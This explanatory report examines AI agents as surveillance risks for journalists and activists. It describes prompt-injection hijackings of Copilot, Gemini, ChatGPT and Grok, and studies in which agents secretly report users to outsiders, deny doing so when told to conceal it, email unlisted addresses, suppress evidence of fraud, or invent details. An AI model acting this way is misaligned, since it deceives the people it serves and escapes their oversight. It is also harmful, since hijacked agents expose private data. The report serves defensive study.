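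An earlier dispute about Muse had a similar outcome. In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. Meta denied that it had done so without consent. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a developer's test of whether an ordinary Mac app could open the Messages database. The system blocked the app because the user had not granted Full Disk Access, a permission that covers most of the files on the computer. Reece was therefore fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission. Reece also noted that Muse had made up its first explanation of how it got Aten's messages, which shows that asking an agent what it has read is not a reliable way to find out.

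Apple has since begun to change these permissions. In October it announced extra controls on Full Disk Access because of the risks from AI agents. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) reports that a November test version split another broad permission, for controlling the device and reading its data, into two options with clearer descriptions. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a December test version let apps request particular private folders instead of the whole disk. These changes should help Mac users who read the prompts carefully, but they don't affect notifications on Android.

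### People who use no agent

Muse could read the message from the sister in the Reuters story whether or not she had installed it. Similarly, Google says in its privacy notice that it processes the sender's data as well as the user's when a user asks Gemini to summarise an email.

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarise, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*. Users can approve each message or let ChatGPT send them automatically. OpenAI said message content stays on the user's computer and is not saved on the company's servers, though users can choose to save conversations to the cloud. OpenAI still has to process the text that ChatGPT reads.

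Suppose a ministry official who doesn't use AI sends an encrypted iMessage to a former colleague, who uses the plug-in to keep up with messages. Apple can't read the message in transit, but ChatGPT reads it after the colleague's computer decrypts it. The official sees nothing to indicate that OpenAI is processing the conversation, and no setting on their own phone can prevent this. If the colleague has turned on automatic sending, ChatGPT may also have written the replies.

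Group chats make exposure much more likely. If one person in twenty let an agent read their messages, a one-to-one conversation would have a 5% chance of exposure. In a chat with twenty other people, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 64% if their choices were independent. They usually aren't, because friends and colleagues tend to adopt the same tools. The risk may well be lower in a group of cautious activists, and it could be much higher in a group of technology reporters.

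The published user numbers are not good enough to replace that made-up 5% with a real figure. People downloaded Muse more than 10 million times between its launch in September and mid-November. Meta says about a quarter of people who set up accounts return each day, which would mean roughly 2.5 million daily users if every download led to an account. Meta is promoting Muse to the more than 3.6 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so the number could grow quickly. For Siri AI and Gemini, the useful figure would be how many people have the screen-reading features turned on, but Apple's announcement and Google's help pages do not include it.

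### Agents against the spyware checklist

The table compares these assistants with spyware on the six functions set out earlier. It covers agents that work as their vendors intend, before anyone has hijacked or coerced them.

| Function | What the agents do | Compared with spyware |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | They give access to the user and, to varying degrees, the vendor. | Weaker. A state has to hijack or coerce the agent first. |
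| Stored data | Siri AI searches messages, mail and photos. Gemini can add call logs, files and connected accounts. Muse has read Signal messages on Android and Mac. | Similar for messages, files and accounts, within the permissions the user has granted. |
| Live sensing | Siri AI and Gemini can read the screen during a request. Recall captures it continuously. Gemini listens for its wake phrase and can use precise location with permission. | Weaker, above all for secret use of the microphone and camera. |
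| Persistence | They keep working after a restart and stop when the user turns them off. Some of their records remain. | Better than many implants at surviving a restart, but much easier to remove. |
| Secrecy | The user can see that the agent is installed, but often not what it has read. Contacts see nothing. | Weaker against the user, similar against the user's contacts. |
| Remote control | Muse takes requests through the web or WhatsApp. Several agents can send messages, and some can make bookings or purchases. | Similar to Candiru's spyware in acting as the user, but with approval checks on some actions. |

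The difference in live sensing matters most to people who fear that someone will listen to their meetings. A Pegasus operator can switch on the microphone when they choose. Gemini waits for its wake phrase, but Google warns that it can mistake another noise for the phrase and that a recording may begin a few seconds before activation. Gemini may therefore record part of a private conversation by accident, which is far less useful to a state than choosing when to listen. Gemini Live, a mode for spoken conversation, can also take in video and screen contents, but only when the user shares them.

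Turning an agent off is also much easier than removing an implant, since no vendor here designed its assistant to resist the user, but the data it has already collected is harder to delete. Someone who stops using Gemini and removes the app today may leave behind 18 months of chats, plus copies of reviewed chats that remain even after the user deletes the originals.

Agents organise what they have read more than most implants do. An implant's operator still has to use their own servers to sort whatever it collects. Spotlight has already indexed the user's messages and mail for Siri to search. Gemini can use past chats to learn the user's interests and preferences, which may include sensitive information. Some users can view and edit a summary of what it has learned. Someone searching an unlocked phone for evidence of a leak could describe the conversation they wanted instead of scrolling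 through years of messages.

They might also find information that the agent made up. Muse seems to have invented the bank balances and purchases it mentioned to some Meta employees. The colleague who offered this explanation said the inventions tended to involve uncomfortable topics such as finances and security. An investigator who treated an agent's summary as a record could suspect someone because of a meeting or payment that never happened.

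## When outsiders hijack an agent

To hijack an agent, an outsider has to get it to read text they have planted. If the agent reads email, knowing the user's address may be enough. In this technique, called prompt injection, the agent follows the planted text as if its user had written it. Researchers have used it against several of the best-known assistants, and vendors have fixed most of the flaws the researchers reported. The remaining danger to a journalist or activist depends on what their agent can access and how many times an attacker is willing to try.

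### Why a model follows planted text

Most software keeps commands separate from data. An ordinary mail program can display the sentence "forward this to all your contacts" without forwarding anything, because it treats the body of a message only as text to show.

An agent's model has no such separation, because the vendor's instructions, the user's request and any fetched material share one context window. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the vendor and the user. But this is a learned tendency that nothing enforces, so a model will sometimes follow planted text that looks enough like a legitimate instruction.

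Users often want an agent to act on instructions in outside material, so developers can't prevent hijacking by training models to ignore all of them. If an editor emails a reporter to ask for a revised draft, a useful agent should probably find the draft and offer to send it. But a stranger could ask for the same draft in the same words. To respond correctly, the agent has to work out who is asking and what the reporter would want.

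OpenAI distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In direct injection, the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. In indirect injection, someone plants instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool. Vendors publish results for both, but only indirect injection threatens the user's privacy.

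A successful injection still exposes nothing if the agent has no private data or no way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the three conditions that Green applied to messaging agents the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The third is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can pass information to whoever runs a website just by requesting a page.

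Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads only what its owner wrote won't encounter planted text, and an agent that can't contact anyone can't send out what it finds. But either restriction would stop an assistant from answering its owner's incoming mail.

### Six published cases

The best-known early case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker with no account or password could extract data by sending one email, despite Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The Aim Labs researchers who found the flaw called it the first zero-click flaw in an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled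 data exfiltration*.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hijacked Gemini with calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, later hijacked it again with message notifications, including those from Signal and WhatsApp. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack needed no malicious app on the phone. Between the two Gemini attacks, the security company Radware found ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can search a user's mail as well as the web (The Record, *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*).

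Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) covers an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested experimental agents that operate Android phones. These agents rely on accessibility data, a description of the screen's contents that Android provides for tools such as screen readers. This data can include text that the user can't see.

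*Fake Context Alignment* (Paganini, 2026) describes what the user had to do in the notification case. The dates for that case come from Particle.news' *Google Says It Has Blocked Notification Attack That Could Hijack Gemini*, and the dates for Grok come from Cyber Security News.

| Target | What the agent could reach | What the user had to do | Result | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | The user's connected Microsoft 365 services | Nothing in particular | Theft of any data in Copilot's context | Reported January 2025, patched by May 2025 | Infosecurity Magazine, SC Media |
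| Gemini (calendar study) | Mail, calendar, files, home devices and some other apps | Ask about mail, events or files | Theft of emails and meeting details, location tracking and live video | Reported February 2025, defences in place by June 2025 | Nassi and colleagues |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | A connected Gmail inbox | Ask for research on the inbox | Theft of names, addresses and other details from emails | Reported June 2025, fixed by early August 2025 | The Record |
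| Gemini on Android (notifications) | Notifications, connected tools and Gemini's memory | Ask Gemini to read notifications | Fake messages, a forced Zoom call and altered memory | Reported August 2025, fixed November 2025 | Paganini, Particle.news |
| Grok | Chats and location | Grok asked for no confirmation | Theft of chat and location data | Reported June 2026, still unfixed on August 19 | Malwarebytes, Cyber Security News |
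| MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two Android agents | The phone's screen and apps | Give the agent an ordinary task | In most tests, disclosure of the phone's build number, a harmless stand-in for private data | Defences proposed but not fully tested | Deivasigamani and colleagues |

The four flaws from 2025 have been fixed, so products shouldn't be judged by them today. The fixes took between about seven weeks and four months. Google fixed the notification flaw on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. Such a fix also protects people who don't update their phones, whereas phone exploits can keep working against them for years.

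The two Gemini cases also show how narrow a fix can be. After the calendar study, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. Yair still got around these defences, and Google had to improve its detection again. xAI acknowledged the report on Grok but gave no date for a fix and did not reply to two later messages from the researchers. The attack worked in about 40% of roughly 20 attempts, and the failures came from technical errors, not from xAI's defences.

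### "Zero-click" means less here than it does for Pegasus

ShadowLeak worked only on people who had connected their mail to ChatGPT, and the attacker had to wait for them to ask Deep Research about their inbox. The user never had to open the malicious email, and Radware's chief technology officer called ShadowLeak "the quintessential zero-click attack". A zero-click Pegasus infection, however, doesn't require the user to do anything.

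The distinction matters little for someone who asks an assistant about their mail every morning. It could disappear with always-on agents such as Muse and Dots, because if an agent checks new mail on its own, planted text may reach it even if the user does nothing.

The hijackings could perform some of the six spyware functions described earlier besides copying stored data. Nassi and colleagues located a user and streamed video of them through Zoom, so a hijacked agent can sometimes provide live sensing. Altering Gemini's long-term memory could give an attacker some persistence without an implant. But the attacker was still limited to Gemini's own tools and permissions, and Google could end the access by changing its servers.

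Hijacking can also harm people without any data leaving the device. In the notification case, Gemini could present a fake message as coming from the user's boss. If a reporter's agent did the same with a fake message from a source, the reporter might go to a meeting the source never proposed. The lethal trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet all three conditions can still deceive its user.

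### How serious were the demonstrations?

Nassi and colleagues had carried out the calendar study's techniques against the working product, though only on their own accounts, and had sent Google videos of all 14 attack scenarios. Google's statement still called the techniques "theoretical". The researchers' description seems more accurate, but tests on their own accounts don't show how often an attack would work on a stranger.

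Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Their rating combines the harm an attack would do with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment, expertise and user action required. Averaging can hide an obstacle. An attack possible only about once a year would score 0 for opportunity, but if it scored 3 on the other five factors, its average would be 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The ratings are therefore better for comparing threats within the study than for estimating anyone's chance of becoming a victim.

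In 420 trials on Android, Deivasigamani and colleagues gave an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's events, and measured how often text planted along the way hijacked it. The results depended heavily on the combination of agent and model. With Google's Gemma model, the attacks succeeded in 82% of trials with the MobileRun agent and 75% with Mobile-Use. With Alibaba's Qwen model, the rates were 54% and 15%.

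Even the best combination, Mobile-Use with Qwen, took at least one unauthorised step in 27.5% of trials, which is worse than the 15% figure suggests. These included some trials in which it never finished what the planted text asked for. Giving agents screenshots as well as accessibility data helped in some configurations but not in others.

These rates don't apply to Siri AI or Gemini. The experiments covered two agent frameworks, two freely downloadable models and one family of phones. Each attack had only five trials per configuration, so a different outcome in one trial would change the rate by 20 percentage points. The results are better evidence that agents differ widely than that any particular agent fails four times in five.

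### Malware that robs an agent

Prompt injection needs no malicious program on the device. Malware can also exploit an agent, but it has to be running already.

In June 2026, attackers planted a worm, malware that spreads by itself, in software that programmers download and trust. According to Bharat Threat Feed's *AI Threat Watch* (2026), a security bulletin for Indian companies, the worm ran when a programmer opened an affected project in a coding tool, and it collected login secrets for cloud services and AI assistants. The tools included Anthropic's Claude Code and VS Code, a widely used code editor, which suggests that the worm did not need to fool an AI model. The bulletin is weak evidence for these details, and it covers an attack on programmers rather than journalists.

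Malware running with a computer owner's privileges can usually copy files without using an agent. An agent makes the theft more rewarding because it may have gathered chats, memories and access to a dozen accounts in one place. Some of that access is through tokens, which keep a program logged in without a password. A thief may be able to use a stolen token from another computer even after the owner has removed the malware. On phones, each app's sandbox makes this theft harder unless the attacker has also gained higher privileges.

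Outsiders could get into the Clawdbot panels described earlier without malware or planted text, because the owners had left them exposed. CyberInsider reports that the panels gave access to conversation histories and to keys and tokens for services such as Slack and Telegram, and that some panels could run commands.

When a state already has an implant on someone's device, an agent with broad access to that person's data and accounts makes spying more convenient. It may also give the state access to accounts that the implant would have taken longer to find. But the state still had to break into the device first, so cases like the June worm are poor evidence that agents could replace exploits.

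### How often attacks succeed now

AI companies publish injection test results in system cards, the reports released with new models. The figures are hard to compare because the companies test different things. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic reported no successful attacks in its browser tests of the next model, Opus 5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's latest comparable figure is GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% on indirect injection defense (Cross, 2026).

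| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
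| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, per attempt | 2.87% | Cross |

The safeguards around Opus 4.8 cut the success rate of hijacking attempts to about one-sixtieth of the rate without them. Anthropic measured this in its own setup, and another company's agent could run the same model without those safeguards. People can therefore tell little about an agent's safety from the model's name alone.

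Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but attacks can still work, and it did fail occasionally in Gray Swan's test. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample, and an attacker may think of something Anthropic didn't include.

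OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. Quoting only the higher figure would make the model look far safer for reading mail than it is. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its test environments and are not the probability of a real breach. VentureBeat also criticizes the earlier GPT-5.5 card, which covered only known attacks, and only against connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

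Independent testing is less encouraging. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has an interest in finding problems, but long tasks are closer to how people use agents than a single question about a web page. None of these tests measures Siri AI, Gemini on Android or Muse as ordinary people use them.

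### One person, many attempts

A success rate of 3% sounds reassuring if it describes the risk from one malicious email. A state that wants a particular reporter's messages can send more than one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt is independent, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of hijacking GPT-6 Sol at least once in 10 attempts, 50% in 24 and 95% in 100, based on its attack success rate of 2.87%. For Opus 4.8 with safeguards, where the rate is 0.5%, the chance would be 39% in 100 attempts.

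Published tests suggest that assuming independent attempts exaggerates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For Claude Opus 4.6, in tests where it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent, success by then would have been virtually certain. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

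The formula overshoots because it applies an average success rate to situations that differ. Suppose attacks always worked on 3% of users' setups and never on the rest. The average success rate would be 3%, and an attacker who sent one person a hundred malicious emails would still have only a 3% chance of success. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts. A skilled attacker who improved between attempts could do better than the formula predicts, so it isn't a strict upper limit.

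Newer models look much better on this measure. Opus 5's 2.0% in Gray Swan's test is the attack success rate after 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 0.13% chance of succeeding, and 100 attempts would have about a 13% chance of at least one success. That is a large improvement on Opus 4.5's 63%, even allowing for differences between the tests, but it is not a small risk for someone whose source could go to prison.

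An attacker can also send another malicious email for almost nothing, though each one gives the target or the vendor another chance to notice. By contrast, each use of an expensive exploit chain risks exposing it to researchers, who could get it fixed. Because attackers can keep sending emails, the success rate after many attempts, with the product's normal safeguards on, is much more useful to a person at risk than the rate for a single attempt.

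### No publicly known state case

No state is publicly known to have spied on a person at risk by hijacking their AI agent. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and the researchers who discovered ShadowLeak and the notification attack saw no sign that anyone had used those flaws. In a report on late 2025, Google said it had not seen state-backed hacking groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products.

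In the published cases, states used AI against dissidents as their own tool. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* describes a ChatGPT account tied to Chinese law enforcement whose user edited status reports on campaigns to harass dissidents and officials abroad. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that suspected state-sponsored groups had used Claude in cyber operations. These cases show interest and some skill, but they don't involve hijacking anyone's assistant.

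Some former military officials expect hijacking to come next. Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit and co-founded a company that found a flaw in Copilot, compared a hijacked chatbot to "having a spy in your ranks", according to Marine Corps Times. His company sells security products, so he has a commercial reason to worry people, but the published flaws make the prediction plausible.

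The lack of known cases is moderately good evidence that states did not commonly hijack agents for surveillance through 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when many more people began giving agents access to their messages. Its strength also depends on whether anyone could detect a hijacking. Kouloglou's Pegasus infections went undetected for years, even though experts knew how to examine the phone. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so examining the victim's phone might have revealed nothing.

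Hijacking an agent is less reliable than using Pegasus and offers fewer functions. A government with a working Pegasus licence therefore has little reason to switch, but one that can't buy such spyware, or has lost access to it, has more reason to experiment.

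## When whoever supplies the agent tells it to report on the user

A deployer, such as an employer or school, writes the agent's standing instructions and can use them to tell it to report on its user. Developers train models to follow these instructions, usually ahead of the user's own requests, so an agent that complies is not malfunctioning. Hijacking an agent from outside is harder, because the attacker has to make it follow text that its developers trained it to ignore.

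*AI Snitches Get Glitches*, by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calls this agentic surveillance. In their definition, an agent supplied by a third party uses its access to watch for particular behaviour and secretly sends someone a report. It also completes the user's task, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

Suppose a clerk in a ministry asks the agent on her work laptop for a daily summary of her mail. If the ministry has also given the agent standing instructions to note any contact with journalists, the agent can write the summary and then use its email tool to send the note to someone else.

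The purpose of the reporting can look harmless. In one demonstration, the researchers set up Anthropic's Cowork agent as if a university's IT department had issued it to a graduate student. They configured it to send the student's advisors a short version of each digest it wrote, supposedly to help the student's research, without telling the student.

### How SurveilBench works

To measure how readily models do this, the researchers built SurveilBench, a set of 330 fictional scenarios in companies, education and policing. Each scenario has eleven documents. Five contain the relevant facts, five are routine, and one is a contact list that can include managers, lawyers, regulators and journalists. Of the 330 scenarios, 303 contain something to report and 27 are innocent.

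The 303 scenarios cover three kinds of risk:

- **Public risk** (90 scenarios) involves serious harm, such as a company leaving contaminated drug batches out of its records.
- **Organisational risk** (105 scenarios) involves breaches of internal rules, such as pasting a secret access key into an AI coding tool.
- **Personal risk** (108 scenarios) involves private or barely work-related matters, such as looking for another job, political activity or religion.

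The personal scenarios matter most here. A third of them concern productivity, but the other 72 concern loyalty or ideology, which are much closer to what a state might want to know about a dissident.

The researchers asked an agent that could write files and send email to summarise each set of documents. They ran every scenario three times and tested ten models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.4 and 5.4 mini, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

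### Reporting that nobody asked for

Six of the ten models sometimes reported users without any instruction to do so. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in a small percentage of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%.

The paper's abstract gives a much lower range, "at least 3–30%", for a group of models that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. The words "at least" make this technically true, but the range does not match the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported in every run of the organisational scenarios, which alone make up 35% of the 303. The figures in the body of the paper are the ones to use.

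"Without any instruction" also needs qualifying. The agent's standing instructions did not mention reporting, but they encouraged it to act boldly on its values and follow its conscience, even against routine procedure. Anthropic had first used this wording to test whether its Claude 4 models would act as whistleblowers. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes how those tests inspired the programmer Theo Browne to build SnitchBench, which runs the same kind of test on other companies' models. An ordinary office assistant probably wouldn't have such instructions, so it might report less often.

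The rates also depend heavily on the test material. The researchers ran four of the models on SnitchBench, a similar test, WhistleBench, and seven scenarios built from real emails at Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. The table shows how often each model emailed a government body when the documents suggested serious wrongdoing.

| Model | SurveilBench, public risk | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
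|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 52% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 20% | 89% | 14% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves consistently across these tests, as the researchers say the models do, but Sonnet 4.6 ranges from 0% to 80%. So for most models, a single benchmark is poor evidence of how often an agent would report someone in a real office.

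Reporting a contaminated drug might save lives, and many people would want an agent to do it. Reporting is harder to defend in the personal scenarios, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the employee to a government recipient in 61% of runs and to the media in 24%. GLM 5.1 reported the employee to someone inside the organisation in 19% of runs. The contact lists may have made reporting more likely by giving the agent the addresses.

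### Reporting on instruction

The researchers then had another model, Opus 4.6, rewrite the standing instructions over a few rounds to catch more of the reportable scenarios without flagging innocent ones. This cost less than $12, and the cost affects how many people an institution could afford to watch.

With the new instructions, nine of the ten models reported in 75 to 97% of scenarios, while GPT 5.4 mini reported in under 20%. The researchers had tuned the instructions only on Sonnet 4.6, so a deployer would not need to tune them again for each model.

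A model's restraint without instructions was a poor predictor of what it would do when instructed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.3 had reported nobody in the earlier test, but all three were among the nine. The results don't show whether GPT 5.4 mini was refusing on ethical grounds or was just worse at following long instructions. OpenAI's filters blocked 35 of the 303 scenarios for both GPT models, but the blocked scenarios varied so widely that the researchers could not tell whether surveillance was the reason.

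Rates were somewhat lower for personal matters. Among the five models for which the paper gives a separate figure for these, reports to someone inside the organisation ranged from 46% of runs for Grok 4.3 to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the instructions concentrated on safety, fraud and dishonesty. The researchers did not test instructions written specifically to find political opponents, which is probably the study's most important gap for people at risk. Such instructions might lead models to report more dissidents, or models might refuse them more often because the purpose would be obvious.

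Most models made no false reports, and the rest reported fewer than 10% of the innocent scenarios. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had used the same 27 innocent scenarios to tune the instructions. Even if a model made no false reports on 27 new scenarios, its true false-report rate could be up to about 10.5%, at the 95% confidence level. In a ministry with 5,000 staff who each asked for one summary a day, a rate of 1% would produce about 50 false reports daily, some of which could put innocent clerks under investigation.

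### What the user would notice

A user would be unlikely to detect the reporting from the quality of the agent's work. In the public-risk scenarios, the agent's summaries scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on a 100-point scale in runs where it sent a report. The drop was larger when the agent also wrote an extra file.

Asking an agent whether it has reported the user works only if the deployer hasn't told it to hide the reports. The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 whether they had contacted anyone about the documents, and all four answered truthfully every time. After the researchers added an instruction to conceal the reports, the models admitted to fewer than 10% of them. A denial is therefore almost no evidence that the agent hasn't reported the user, though an admission is worth taking seriously.

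The researchers also looked for ways users could stop an agent that had been told to report on them. One method stopped five of the ten models from reporting and cut reporting below 10% in two more, but it barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user often won't know which model the deployer has chosen, and a failed attempt could look suspicious. The researchers think users are at a disadvantage because they have fewer resources than an institution and can only react to what it does.

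Some security improvements may make the user's position worse. GPT-6 Sol's 99.99% resistance to direct prompt injection helps a company whose customers are trying to misuse its chatbot. But if the agent's higher-priority instructions are to report on the user, the same resistance would presumably make it very hard for the user to persuade it to stop.

### Agents that reported the employer

Some of the emails in the personal scenarios were complaints about the monitoring itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the employer's surveillance to a government recipient in 36% of runs, and to someone inside the organisation in 14%. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 reported it much less often. Gemini sent some of its emails to addresses that were not on the contact list, including one that appeared to belong to a state civil rights office.

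Gemini 3.1 Pro often reported the employee as well, so employees can't count on this behavior to protect them. A complaint about monitoring can also reveal what the employer was monitoring. If an agent guesses the address of a civil rights office, it might send an employee's political or religious views to a stranger while trying to help.

Users also can't count on models to take their side against an institution. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario where the models could suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. Most chose to suppress it, though some strongly resisted. Across the two studies, models have reported employees, reported employers and covered up for employers. Their behavior seems to depend a great deal on the model and the scenario, neither of which a person at risk controls.

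### Whether newer models refuse

SurveilBench used invented text documents, one basic agent design and one kind of task. A real workplace also has images, recordings and many other file types, and commercial agents may have safeguards that the test agent lacked. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since.

Anthropic updated its tests of tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, and found that the model performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests overall. This is not very reassuring, because SurveilBench tuned its surveillance instructions on Sonnet 4.6.

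Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, followed in September. It describes tests in which another model plays a user who gradually steers a long conversation towards something harmful. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions), Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on tracking and surveillance. The system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai improved results across the tests. But a deployer that builds its own agent on the model writes its own system prompt, and may leave those protections out.

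Separate tests on influence operations included profiling dissidents and activists. They covered 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and Anthropic counted even partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure. Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on most of the long-conversation tests, and Anthropic did not list influence operations among the areas where Mythos 5.1 did worse.

These tests mostly measure something different from SurveilBench. In Anthropic's tests, the user wants to spy on somebody, and the model should refuse. In agentic surveillance, the user is the target, and the order comes from the party whose instructions the model normally follows. So a model could be very good at refusing to help a stalker and still report a clerk to her ministry.

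Two other findings are more relevant to the clerk's situation. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to make false statements when instructed to in a system prompt, if it judged the harm to be low. A deployer's order to deny having sent a report could meet those conditions if the model treated the report as routine compliance. The September results no longer describe Anthropic's latest models, because it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

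### Real workplaces

No real case of agentic surveillance seems to have become public since *AI Snitches Get Glitches* appeared in June 2026. The closest example is probably Patty, a chatbot in the headsets of Burger King staff. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty tells workers when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. It helps and monitors the same person, as a surveillance agent would. But Burger King announced Patty publicly, and *AI Snitches Get Glitches* defines agentic surveillance as secret.

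Most AI monitoring at work is more conventional. Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses a system built on OpenAI's technology to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). The system isn't an assistant that those workers use for their own tasks. In California, a coalition of labour and research groups has described dozens of monitoring platforms, many of which collect data without workers' knowledge or consent, as Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*

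Employers can also read what staff type into an assistant without telling it to report anything. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Microsoft logs every interaction with Copilot and keeps copies of prompts and answers in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. It adds that no employer has been shown to have disciplined someone over the contents of such a log. Searching a log takes more effort than receiving a report, but it lets an employer look for things that nobody thought to watch for at the time. A state might be able to demand these records from the employer.

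Bussewitz (2026) found in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that thousands of employers already monitor their workers' location, productivity and communications. Many therefore have little need for a secretly instructed agent, which may partly explain the lack of known cases. Cases may also have gone unnoticed, because the deployer controls the agent's instructions and often its logs, and a user who asks the agent may get a false answer. The absence of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that agentic surveillance isn't happening. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES*, a campaign letter to AI companies, asks that anyone affected by an agent be able to see when it is working, what data it is using and why. Such disclosure would make hidden reporting much harder if it also covered the deployer's instructions.

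### Assistants from governments

Governments have begun giving people AI assistants, on terms that vary a good deal. Malta offers a free year of ChatGPT Plus to people who complete an online AI course. OpenAI (2026) announced the programme in May, with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority managing distribution. Min (2026) reports in *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* that applicants must be registered with the country's online identity system.

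The Maltese government is paying for a product that OpenAI already sells to the public, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no government access to people's chats or special instructions for the model. On that evidence, Malta is closer to someone buying a subscription as a gift than to an employer configuring an agent. But a public authority does handle the list of people who receive accounts, and in a more repressive country such a list could help the state decide whose records to demand from the vendor.

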